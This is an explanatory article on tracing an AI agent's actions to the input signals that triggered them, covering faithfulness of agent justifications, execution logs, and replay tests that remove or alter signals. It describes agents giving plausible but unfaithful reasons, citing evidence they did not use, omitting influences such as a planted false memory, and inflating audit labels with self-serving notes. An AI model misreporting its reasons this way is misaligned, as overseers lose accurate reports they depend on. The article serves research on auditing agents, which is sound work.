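# Explaining an AI agent's actions by the input signals that triggered them

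## What it means to explain an action by its trigger

An AI agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, editing a file or asking the user a question, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Agents often give reasons for their actions. A coding agent may write that it changed a file because a test crashed there, or that it stopped to ask a question because the instructions left something unspecified. Such reasons refer to input signals. An input signal is a particular piece of information available to the agent, or a noticeable absence of information, that could affect what it does. A trigger is an input signal that did affect which action the agent chose. A justification is the agent's own statement of why it acted, written before or after the action.

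A reason that justifies an action may not be what triggered it. For example, an agent may cite an error message that is a good reason for an edit, even though it would have made the same edit without seeing the message. A reader cannot tell this from the wording of the explanation.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model assembles a text prompt that includes the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user. The message may be a report that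 the work is done or a follow-up question.

All the text that the model can see when it chooses an action is the context. In Codex the context opens with a system message, the definitions of the tools, standing instructions, and notes on permissions and the working folder. Only then comes the user's request. From there it grows, because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one with the latest tool call and its output at the end. An error message from the third step is therefore still in view at the thirtieth. (When the text gets too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter list of items that stands in for the conversation so far, so an early signal may survive only in compressed form.)

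Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, represent a run of this kind as a sequence of states, actions and observations, $(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, s_T)$. Older methods of explaining AI systems score how much each part of one input contributed to one prediction. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the matching question for an agent is "why this action now", given the alternatives open to it at that point. They then treat the whole sequence as what needs explaining, since success and failure belong to the run as a whole. "Why did it do that?" is a narrower question about what led to one action, $a_t$. Earlier steps matter to the answer only through what they left in the context, because the model has no memory of the run beyond the context Codex sends with each request.

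### A crashing export

Suppose a user reports that a program's export function crashes. The agent runs a test and gets back an exception trace, the error output that shows the chain of function calls leading to the crash. The trace ends in the export file with `KeyError: 'email'`, the error Python raises when code looks up an entry that does not exist. Some user records apparently have no email address. The user didn't specify whether to export those records with an empty cell, export them with a placeholder, or leave them out.

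The agent edits the export file so that a missing address no longer stops the program, and cites the exception trace. It also asks the user what the export should contain for people without an address, and cites the missing requirement.

A cited signal is one that the justification names as a reason for the action. A supporting signal gives good grounds for the action, whether or not it affected the choice. A signal is influential if changing it would have changed the action or its probability. The definition includes probability because language models usually pick their output with some randomness. The same context can lead to an edit on one run and a question on the next, so changing an influential signal may only change how often each occurs.

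In the happy case all of this is true of one signal. The agent cites the exception trace, the trace is a good reason for the edit, and without the trace there would have been no edit. But each relation can also hold alone:

- **Cited only.** The test run also printed a warning about an outdated library that the export does not use. The agent lists the warning among its reasons, though it would have made the same edit without it.
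- **Supporting only.** Earlier in the run the agent opened the database definition, where a comment marks the email field as optional. The comment is a good reason to allow for missing addresses, but the agent neither mentions it nor depends on it.
- **Influential only.** The same repair would have worked just as well in the file that loads the user records. The agent chose the export file because a folder listing happened to show it first, which is no reason to prefer it and which the agent does not mention.

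The troublesome case is when the agent cites a signal that supports the action but had no influence on it. The exception trace could easily be such a signal, because the user had already written that the export crashes, and that alone may have been enough to lead the agent to the export file.

Whether they were enough depends on what counts as the action. The user's report might explain why the agent edited the export file, but it can hardly explain why the edit dealt with the email field, since the user never mentioned email. So the trace may have had no influence on which file the agent edited but a great deal on what it wrote there. Asking "instead of what?" helps specify the action. The agent edited this file instead of that one, made this change instead of another, and made an edit instead of asking a question, and each of these contrasts can have a different trigger.

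People tend to ask questions in this form. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports that, of 168 questions users asked about the output of automated planners, 151 asked why the plan contained one specific decision rather than another. Automated planners are programs that compute a sequence of actions from a formal description of a task. *Explainable Planning* (2017) explains that a general answer such as "Because it got me closer to the goal" is inadequate because it is true of nearly every step in a sensible plan, while the person asking wants a particular piece of knowledge that they lack.

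Philosophers have long drawn similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on, and from reasons that merely explain what the person did. For example, a government may have an excellent reason to tax sugary drinks (less child obesity) but do so because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Supporting signals correspond fairly well to normative reasons, and influential signals to explanatory ones. Cited signals have no exact counterpart, because a motivating reason actually guided the person, whereas a cited signal is only what the agent reports, and the report may be wrong.

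The encyclopedia's other main example, Othello, also applies to AI agents. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. Similarly, if the exception trace came from an outdated copy of the program, it would still have led to the edit, even though there was no fault to repair. Would the outdated trace also support the edit? Philosophers disagree about the human version of this question. Objectivists hold that only facts can give someone a good reason to act, while perspectivists hold that a reasonable false belief can do so too. Whether the trace influenced the edit does not depend on which view is right.

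### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. For triggers, the definition of faithfulness is slightly narrower. A faithful justification names what influenced the action and doesn't present anything else as a reason, but it doesn't have to explain how the model got from, for example, an exception trace to particular lines of code.

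One of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples is a system with an extra component that writes explanations, which its developers have trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to produce the sort of explanation a person would give, but nothing ties its output to how the system reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

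People cannot check whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Usefulness is not a reliable test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the basis for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with meaningful words highlighted and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

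A reviewer who finds the agent's remark about the `KeyError` convincing has learned that the trace supports the edit. That may be enough for her to accept the change, but it doesn't tell her whether something else in the context influenced the agent, or what the agent will do next time. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) proposes that a coding agent should justify a bug fix by citing the original issue report, the failing test, the earlier change that introduced the fault and any design rule that limits the solution. In the paper's example, a crash in a payment service much like the export crash, the agent also states an assumption for the developer to confirm. These are good requirements, but they mostly concern whether the evidence supports the fix. An agent could meet all of them with a justification that it assembled after the fact and that omits what caused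 it to make the fix.

Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the action was right. A faithful justification of a bad edit may sound foolish, and a reviewer who marks it down for that is grading plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as pass or fail. Their reason is that any explanation simplifies, so it will go wrong on some inputs. For example, an agent's justifications might be reliable when they cite error messages and unreliable when they cite gaps in a request. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions, that the results can vary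 across tasks and models, and that validating the measures is still an open problem.

### Standing conditions and absences

If influencing an action were enough to make something its trigger, nearly everything would be a trigger. The agent might have acted differently without the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the top of the context, and it might have done almost anything with different training. Both are standing conditions, like the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. Training helps explain why this model responds to crashes by editing code, but it is not an input signal because it is not in the context. The system prompt is in the context, but it was there before the agent opened any files, so it cannot by itself explain why the edit came straight after the test run.

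Whether an input counts as a trigger or as background depends on the question being asked, though. Suppose the system prompt tells the agent to ask whenever requirements are unclear. Within this run, the gap in the request triggered the agent's question, and the instruction was background. But someone comparing this agent with a version that lacks the instruction can rightly say that the instruction made the difference. Standing conditions can also change partway through a run. Bolin explains that when the permissions change during a Codex conversation, the software appends a new message with the new permissions. That message arrives at a definite step, just as an error message does, so it can also be a trigger.

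A missing requirement is an odder trigger because there is no line of text to point to. The request also leaves out the colour of the column headings and many other details, and the agent asked about none of them. This omission mattered, if it did, because the exception trace showed that some users have no address, and the request doesn't specify how the program should handle them. An absence becomes an input signal only when there is an expectation of what should be there. Here the expectation came from the trace, so the agent's question plausibly had two triggers that worked together. Without the crash, or with a clear rule in the request, the agent would have had nothing to ask. An absence is therefore tested by filling the gap, whereas an ordinary signal is tested by removing or changing it.

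### Agents with their triggers written down

For an older family of agents, finding the trigger takes no experiment. Belief-desire-intention agents, BDI agents for short, hold explicit beliefs about the world and explicit goals, and choose among plans that a programmer has usually written in advance. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, give the rules for AgentSpeak, a language for programming them. Every AgentSpeak plan has the form

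$$te : ct \leftarrow h$$

where $te$ is the triggering event, $ct$ is a condition on the agent's beliefs and $h$ is the list of things to do. One of their plans starts when the agent learns of a concert by some artist. On condition that the agent likes the artist, it adopts the goal of booking tickets. The announcement is the trigger and the liking is a standing condition, and the programmer has put them in separate slots. When an event occurs, the interpreter collects the plans whose triggering event matches it, keeps those whose condition follows from the agent's current beliefs, and picks one to carry out. Beliefs can even carry a label for their source, such as the agent's own perception or a message from another agent.

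Absences also fit this scheme. In the algorithm described in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026), the agent deletes a belief when it no longer perceives what it believed, and the deletion is an event that can start a reaction. That covers things that disappear, but the export requirement was never there. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) matches this case more closely, because its method counts conditions that failed to hold among an agent's reasons. The example agent in that paper can get coffee from a kitchen, from the office of a colleague, Ann, or from a shop. Asked why it fetched its own staff card, it can answer in part that Ann was not in her office, which ruled out getting coffee there. It can find this absence because the program lists Ann's presence as a condition to check.

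Winikoff computes such answers from the program, the record of actions and the conditions that held at the time. The full answer about the staff card has six parts. If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, two remain: it had a card, and it preferred using its own. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose the same approach for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. The rover abandons one waypoint for another when its sensors report an obstacle. A separate explainer component keeps a record of which events trigger which plans, so it can give the obstacle as the reason. (This is a design, which they had yet to build.)

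The triggering event is only part of an explanation. Bordini and colleagues object that a plan to make tea in response to the event "thirsty" leaves its goal unstated, in the designer's mind. They want programmers to attach every reaction to an explicit goal. Accurate explanations are also not always helpful. Winikoff tested explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred contrastive ones, but no clear benefit from giving explanations at all. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than none.

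A language-model agent has no such list of plans. If a programmer had written the export agent in AgentSpeak, one plan might begin with the event of a failed test and another with the lack of a rule for missing addresses, and anyone could look up which plan had fired. A language model instead computes its actions from the context using billions of numerical weights set by training, and every part of the context is available to every choice. No field labels the exception trace as the event and the system prompt as the condition. The agent can say which was which, but its statement is another output of the same model. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such self-reports can diverge from the real causes of behaviour, especially when tool results, memory updates or retrieved documents dominate the later decisions. Investigators therefore have to infer the trigger from the log of the run and from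 what the agent does when someone alters the signal.

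## Recording an agent's reason and checking it against the log

An execution log, which many papers call an execution trace, is the step-by-step record of an agent's run. It holds the messages the agent received, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning text the software saved. A reviewer can check the agent's justification against the log, at least in part. How useful the check is depends on how the justification was produced.

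### Three ways to get a reason

Many agents write some reasoning before each action. The export agent might write that the test fails because a user record has no email field, and then request the edit. The model writes this with its whole context available but before it knows how the edit will turn out, so it can't cite anything that happens later. The reasoning also becomes part of the context from which the model computes the action, so it can influence the action. The model may still name the wrong signal. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions.

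Developers can instead make the agent fill in a field with each action. The software numbers the items in the context, say 7 for the user's report and 12 for the exception trace, and the agent enters the numbers of the items it relied on. A program can then check whether item 12 exists, and a reader can judge whether it supports the action. Because language models write their output in order, the field can affect the action only if it comes first. Otherwise, the model fills it in after it has already made the choice.

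Citations of this kind also give developers something to train on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained three small open models to pick an option for a user while reading misleading material, such as invented endorsements. A judge model scored how well clean evidence supported each stated reason. The average score, $F$, runs from 0 to 1 and entered the reward together with $D$, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for a wrong one:

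$$R = -1 + 1.5D + 0.5F$$

After training, $F$ rose from 71% to 99% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the share of right decisions rose from 59% to 71%. Huang and colleagues call $F$ faithfulness, but it measures whether each reason is supported, not whether the reasons together justify the decision. Part of the gain in $F$ came from giving fewer reasons, since 15–23% of the models' replies after training gave just one. A separate analysis of the correct decisions confirmed that the models also chose better evidence. This kind of training rewards an agent for citing what it can defend, which may not be what influenced it.

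Someone can also ask the agent's own model, or a different one, for an explanation after the run. Without any memory of the run, the agent's own model has to reconstruct its reasons from the log like any other reader, though it may be better at guessing what a model with its own weights would do. Hindsight can also distort the explanation. For example, if the user answers the agent's question about missing addresses with "leave the cell empty" after the edit, a later account might cite that preference as a reason for the edit. Readers can catch this mistake if the log has reliable timestamps, because a signal cannot influence an earlier action.

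### Citation errors and attribution gaps

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' actions and the evidence behind them. They represent a run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of content, such as messages and tool outputs, and events, such as tool calls. The graph has nine kinds of link, and each needs a different kind of proof. The software around the agent can record directly that a tool call used a file or generated an output. To judge whether a piece of content supports an action, someone has to compare the two. Two other kinds of link, "trigger" and "depend-on", are claims about what would have happened otherwise. A "trigger" link connects a step to what caused it, and a "depend-on" link connects it to what shaped its details. In the export example, the user's report might have triggered the edit while the exception trace shaped what the agent wrote.

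The graph also records whether the software logged each link, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent merely declared it. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest.

Two kinds of mistake follow from these distinctions. In a citation error, the agent cites an item as a reason for its action, but a careful reader finds that it is not one. An example is the warning about the outdated library, which the export does not use. In an attribution gap, an item influenced the action, but the justification leaves it out. Examples would be the folder listing that happened to show the export file first, or a planted false memory that causes an action while supporting nothing. A reader can find a citation error by comparing texts, but finding an attribution gap also requires evidence of influence.

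In the troublesome case from the export example, the agent cites a signal that supports the action but didn't influence it. This case differs from the previous two and passes every check on citations.

### From feature scores to logs

Older methods such as SHAP and LIME do try to measure influence, by scoring the parts, or features, of an input. Chaduvula and colleagues first applied them to a program that sorts job advertisements into IT and other work. Words like "software" pushed the prediction towards IT, and for the simpler of two classifiers the ranking of features stayed much the same when the inputs changed slightly (a rank correlation of 0.86). For an agent, a score for one step does not show what else the agent could have done, or how an early mistake led to a later one. Chaduvula and colleagues still think such scores can be informative for an agent if they come with the available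 actions, the state of the run and some way of combining the steps.

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which bundles an explanation with the evidence and circumstances it refers to and signs of whether it is reliable. For the export edit, the packet might contain the agent's justification, the exception trace with the exact tool call, and the result of running the step again. They also want to match the agent's stated intentions with the actions that followed, to show where the two differ.

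They tested explanations from logs on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. GPT-5 read each log without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the state of the task. On the airline tasks, the agent lost track of the state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The success rate was therefore 36 percentage points lower with the fault, or 49% lower in relative terms, and the abstract gives the relative figure. (The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper elsewhere counts 28 and 22.) On the web tasks, the agent chose tools poorly in 48% of failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones, but two successes are too few to conclude much.

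For their comparison with SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a small model to predict success from the six rule violations and applied SHAP to that model. They did not score parts of the agent's context for their effect on an action. SHAP ranked the violations sensibly overall but could not locate the fault in a particular run, as expected, since the small model's input did not include the steps. The experiment therefore supports reading logs to diagnose failures, but it does not show whether scoring the context at a single step can find a trigger.

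### Marking every requirement at every step

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning an agent's whole log into a report that a reader can audit. The method uses the log to work out what the agent treated as settled at each step and whether any entry supported it, without asking the agent for its reasons.

The method first rewrites the log in a standard format. Each step contains an action and its observations, and each observation has one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Tool inputs and tool outputs are separate types because the agent writes the inputs, while the outputs come from its environment. A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements small enough to check one at a time.

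For each requirement $r$ at each step $t$, a language model proposes three marks, which can be 1 or 0:

- $\beta_t(r)$ is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as resolved.
- $\epsilon_t^{\text{int}}(r)$ is 1 if there is internal evidence for it, meaning something the agent itself wrote, such as a reflection or a tool input.
- $\epsilon_t^{\text{ext}}(r)$ is 1 if there is external evidence for it, such as a tool output.

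Every 1 needs a pointer to the place in the log that backs it. If $x$ stands for any of the three marks and $\text{supp}_x(r)$ for its set of pointers, the rule is

$$x_t(r) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{supp}_x(r) \neq \varnothing.$$

Ordinary code, rather than a model, checks the pointers. It discards any pointer whose entry doesn't exist or is the wrong type, for example when the agent cites its own reflection as external evidence. A mark without a valid pointer stays at 0. The method can also optionally test whether the text at the pointer entails the requirement.

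The three marks then determine a label. The table shows all eight combinations for one requirement from the export example, finding out why the export crashes. The agent's behaviour fits the evidence only in the first four rows.

| $\beta$ | $\epsilon^{\text{int}}$ | $\epsilon^{\text{ext}}$ | Label | What the agent might have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded | Reads the exception trace, notes that the email field is missing, edits the file |
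| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded | Writes that a missing email field causes the crash and makes the edit, without running a test |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | Reads the exception trace and edits the file without comment |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap | Has found no cause yet and keeps looking |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | Edits the file with nothing in the log to show why |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence | Has written down the cause but keeps looking for one |
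| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence | Has the exception trace but keeps looking elsewhere |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition | Has the exception trace and has written down the cause, but keeps looking |

The agent's question to the user is a harder case. Suppose the list of requirements includes knowing what to export for people without an address. When the agent asks, all three marks are 0 and the label is "genuine gap", which fits the evidence. If the agent had silently filled in a placeholder instead, the label would be "ungrounded". Both labels depend on the requirement being on the list. The method allows requirements to be added during a run, but in the experiments Vineis and colleagues drew up the whole list at the start from the user's goal. Here the user mentioned only a crash, so that list would probably leave out the missing addresses, and the report would not show the gap that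 prompted the question.

An agent can also get a better label easily. If it writes "the user wants a placeholder" before filling one in, that sentence may count as internal evidence, and the label changes from "ungrounded" to "self grounded". The reader can at least see from the new label that only the agent's own words support the choice.

Finally, a language model writes a short account of the run. Its instructions restrict it to the labelled report, so it doesn't have to piece the run together from the raw log.

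Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 logs of agents that answered questions with the help of tools such as web search and code execution. For 32 of the logs, which came from 12 questions, an annotator filled in the same kind of report by hand. The score was the share of the annotator's entries that a generated report reproduced, and an entry with any mistake counted as wrong. The full method averaged 0.816. A language model that filled in the report in one go averaged 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero. This strict scoring exaggerates the gap, because a roughly correct report can still score zero. The full method scored 0.904 on an agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls, but 0.644 on a set of published logs that contain mostly reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

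Human raters compared the resulting accounts with accounts that a model had written straight from the log, judging 26 pairs on four criteria for a total of 104 comparisons. They preferred the full method's account in 80 comparisons and the direct account in one. They judged 46% of the direct accounts untrue to the log but 73% reasonably complete, so someone who had not read the log could easily have mistaken a bad account for a good one.

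An automated judge found a smaller advantage for the full method, rating it 0.62 points higher on a four-point scale for overall quality across 416 pairs, compared with 1.35 points for the human raters across their 26 pairs. The judge was also much more lenient towards the direct accounts. Of the 23 that both had rated, it approved 83% and the humans approved 22%. It did better when it could compare an account with the structured report, catching 14 of the 16 accounts that humans had found untrue to the log.

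Vineis and colleagues call their explanations faithful in the sense that they match the log, so an explanation can be faithful in every detail and still name the wrong trigger.

### When a second model explains the agent

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement in which a language model explains another agent's actions as they happen. The agent tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. It is an active inference agent rather than a language model, so it holds explicit probabilities about the world and chooses actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. At every step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the agent's estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and had to explain the action in one sentence.

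For ten steps, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to each demand reading, which pushed the agent's estimate off by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations from those steps included any doubt about the readings, and one described the agent's response as routine. That explanation may well have been faithful in a sense, since the agent probably did raise generation because of the reading. But as with Othello, the belief was false, and an operator would need to know that too. It is hard to say how bad this failure was, because Raval and colleagues tried only one size of error, about 0.9% of grid capacity, and did not check whether a simple statistical test would have caught it.

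Each model also received 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, although its planner had a better option in the other direction. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini in 19. The explanations presented the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast, and the figures they cited were correct. But the models never saw the expected free energy on which the agent based its choice, so their reasons could only be guesses.

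The prompt made this more likely. Its question about why the agent chose the action presupposed a good reason, and its instructions were to focus on practical implications rather than the maths. Raval and colleagues have not yet tried a neutral prompt. Their records do not show how they selected the 20 cases, and they did not test whether the explanations would mislead real operators.

### Whether structured explanations help people

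Two small studies of coding agents measured how well people understand a run. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that sorts a failed run into a category, draws a diagram of it, explains the cause and recommends fixes. Ten technical and ten non-technical participants each looked at three different failures, one as a raw log, one as a raw log with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a structured report.

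| | Raw log | Log and chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause correct, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause correct, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Minutes to understand, technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Minutes to understand, non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

These differences are large, but each figure comes from ten people who saw one failure each in that format. The structured report also told participants the root cause, so the study partly measures whether they could understand an answer they had been given. That answer was not always right, as the system put 26 of 32 failures into the correct category.

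Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested VibeTrace, a tool that stays closer to the bare log. It draws a coding agent's run as a graph of actions, marks failed actions in red, and shows an action's details when the user clicks on it. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it went wrong and why, using the graph for five and the ordinary terminal output for the other five. They got 95% right with the graph, taking 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the terminal output, taking 99.7 seconds. The participants still had to find the answers themselves, so this is better evidence that organising a log helps people to read it.

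Before building the tool, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned whether agents' summaries of their own work were reliable and preferred a record of observable actions. In one example case, however, a user with the graph open looked at three errors one by one and still learned the root cause from the agent's closing summary.

The questions in both studies were about why a run had failed. Someone can answer such a question correctly, for instance by finding that the agent had no permission to write files, without knowing what led the agent to choose any particular action.

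### Where the log runs out

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra) presents a coding agent whose log is a database of linked actions, files and policy decisions, with ready-made queries for developers. The "why" query returns the actions in order, along with the tools and files involved. It follows a link from each action to the one just before it, which the paper describes as a causal chain. For the export edit, the query would return the failed test and then the edit, but that order doesn't establish whether the test led to the edit.

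Their "why not" query, which covers actions that the system refused, is based on better evidence. When a policy blocks a command, the code that enforces the policy records which rule it applied, so the log contains the actual cause of the refusal. The same is true of the AgentSpeak interpreter. A log can record a trigger if a program made the choice by an explicit rule, but the language model's own choices leave no such entry.

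Wang and colleagues leave order out of their list of links because a step that follows another doesn't necessarily depend on it. More detailed logging doesn't establish dependence either, because a developer could record every word the model reads and writes and still not know what would have happened if one of them had been different. For an agent that auditors will later examine, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging whole steps and spending the rest of the budget on the means to replay a run with changes and on careful human judgements of what supports what.

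In the export example, the log shows that the exception trace was in the context before the agent made the edit, and a reader can confirm that the trace supports the edit. The method of Vineis and colleagues would identify external evidence for the edit whether or not the agent left a comment. It would identify the same evidence even if the user's report had already determined which file the agent would edit. To find out whether the trace influenced the edit, someone has to rerun the agent from that step with the trace removed or changed.

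## Testing a cited signal by removing or changing it

A removal test replays a single decision. The tester takes the context exactly as it stood before the agent chose the edit, deletes the exception trace, leaves everything else alone and asks the model for its next action. Since the model's choices are partly random, the tester asks many times with the trace and many times without it. If $a$ is the action, $c$ the full context and $s$ the signal, the effect of the signal is

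$$\text{effect}(s) = P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c \text{ without } s),$$

and the share of runs that contain the action estimates each probability.

Another set of runs, used as a control, rewords the trace without changing its meaning. Models sometimes respond to even trivial changes in their input, and these runs measure how large that response is.

### Replaying the edit

Suppose the agent edits the export file in 18 of 20 runs with the full context, 5 of 20 without the trace, and 17 of 20 with the trace reworded. (These numbers and those in the next two examples are invented.) Removing the trace lowers the rate from 90% to 25%, while rewording it lowers the rate only to 85%. So the trace was influential, but it was not strictly necessary, since the agent still made the edit in a quarter of the runs without it, presumably because the user had reported that the export crashes.

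Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the true value behind an observed proportion, is 70% to 97% with the trace and 11% to 47% without it. These ranges are far enough apart that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The 5-point drop from rewording could easily be chance, though a test of this size would also miss a real effect that small.

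Rerunning the whole task without the trace is a less reliable test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replay to find out why agents fail, explains that later steps may then diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps everything before the decision fixed and changes only what the model sees at that point. This also takes little computation, because the model only has to propose its next tool call, not execute it.

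Following the consequences further requires restoring the agent's surroundings as well as its context. Canale and Soulis (2026) do this in *ReplayRCA* to test whether a different action at one step would have rescued a failed run. Their software repeats every recorded action in a simulated back office and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original action, and the score is the difference between the two success rates. The second set of runs is a placebo that accounts for the chance that the agent would have recovered anyway and for any effect of the restart.

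The export test needs a replayed baseline for a similar reason. The tester picked the original run because it contained the edit, so the tester can't use that run to estimate how often the agent makes the edit.

A model's randomness is hard to turn off. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models on shared servers give varying outputs even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. This happens because the way a server groups requests affects how it rounds its calculations. A model on the tester's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, gave identical outputs on replay.

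### Supplying what was missing

To test whether the gap in the request led to the agent's question, the tester fills the gap, for instance by adding an instruction to leave the cell empty when a user has no address. Suppose the agent asks its question in 14 of 20 runs with the original request and in 3 of 20 with the added instruction.

The placebo here is an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one that sets the colour of the column headings. This control matters even more than it did for the trace, because a longer and more detailed request might make an agent less inclined to ask about anything. The agent's rate of asking drops from 70% to 15% with the relevant sentence but only to 65% (13 of 20 runs) with the irrelevant one, so the missing information about addresses did influence the agent's decision to ask.

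If the trace was the question's other trigger, removing it would also stop the question, and each test would attribute nearly the whole effect to the signal it tested. Shah demonstrates this with an artificial run that ends badly only if two steps both go wrong. Testing the steps one at a time gave them a combined responsibility greater than the true total of 0.91. Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of the other steps, gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of that total.

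### When either of two signals is enough

The opposite arrangement is more dangerous, because it can make an important signal look irrelevant. Suppose that the user's report names the export file outright, and the tester gets these results:

| Context | Runs in which the agent edits the export file |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18 of 20 |
| Without the exception trace | 16 of 20 |
| Without the user's mention of the file | 17 of 20 |
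| Without either | 2 of 20 |

Removing either signal alone has little more effect than a harmless rewording. Someone who ran only those two tests would conclude that neither signal mattered, even though together they account for nearly all of the edits. A small effect from a single removal therefore means that the agent didn't need that signal given everything else in the context, but it may still have used it.

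In this case, it is unclear whether to call a justification that cites the trace faithful. The trace had at most a weak influence by the definition used so far, but calling the justification unfaithful would be harsh. It is probably fairest to report the table itself.

The number of runs needed to test every pair of signals grows quickly. A context with 30 entries contains 435 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times takes 8,700 runs. Testing pairs can also miss groups of three signals that back each other up. In practice, the tester has to read the log for other entries that carry the same information and remove them together.

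In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a real case of a substitute signal. Their agent examines chest X-rays for conditions such as fluid around the lungs, and can call a tool that picks out a suspicious region and returns a score. When they masked the region the tool had picked, the score did not change, because the tool picked the next-best region instead. Masking the regions human experts had marked lowered the score by 0.133, compared with 0.084 for random regions.

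Huang and colleagues then tested the agent rather than the tool, on the 77 cases where it had adopted evidence. Masking the region involved raised the agent's Brier score from 0.441 to 0.470. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not), so lower is better. They conclude that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions.

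This is weak support for such a strong conclusion. The paper reports no random-region control for the agent, although its own test of the tool showed that masking random regions does damage too. It gives no interval for the change of 0.029. The agent was doing badly to begin with, since always answering 50% would score 0.25. The paper also describes the evidence score in this version of the agent as non-visual, which makes it hard to see how the masked region could have been the evidence the agent adopted.

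### Odd contexts and leftover copies

Deleting the exception trace leaves a context in which the agent ran a test and got no output. The agent might run the test again because the output is missing, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the missing edit to the loss of the trace's content. It is better to replace the trace with something the test could have returned. The replacement also determines what the experiment measures. A message that the test passed shows whether the agent needed a failure to make the edit, while a trace that ends in the file that loads the user records shows whether the agent goes to the file the trace identifies.

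Natural replacements are hard to produce automatically. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted random adjectives and adverbs into short texts and had a model rate how natural the results were. They found that many of the top 20% were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%.

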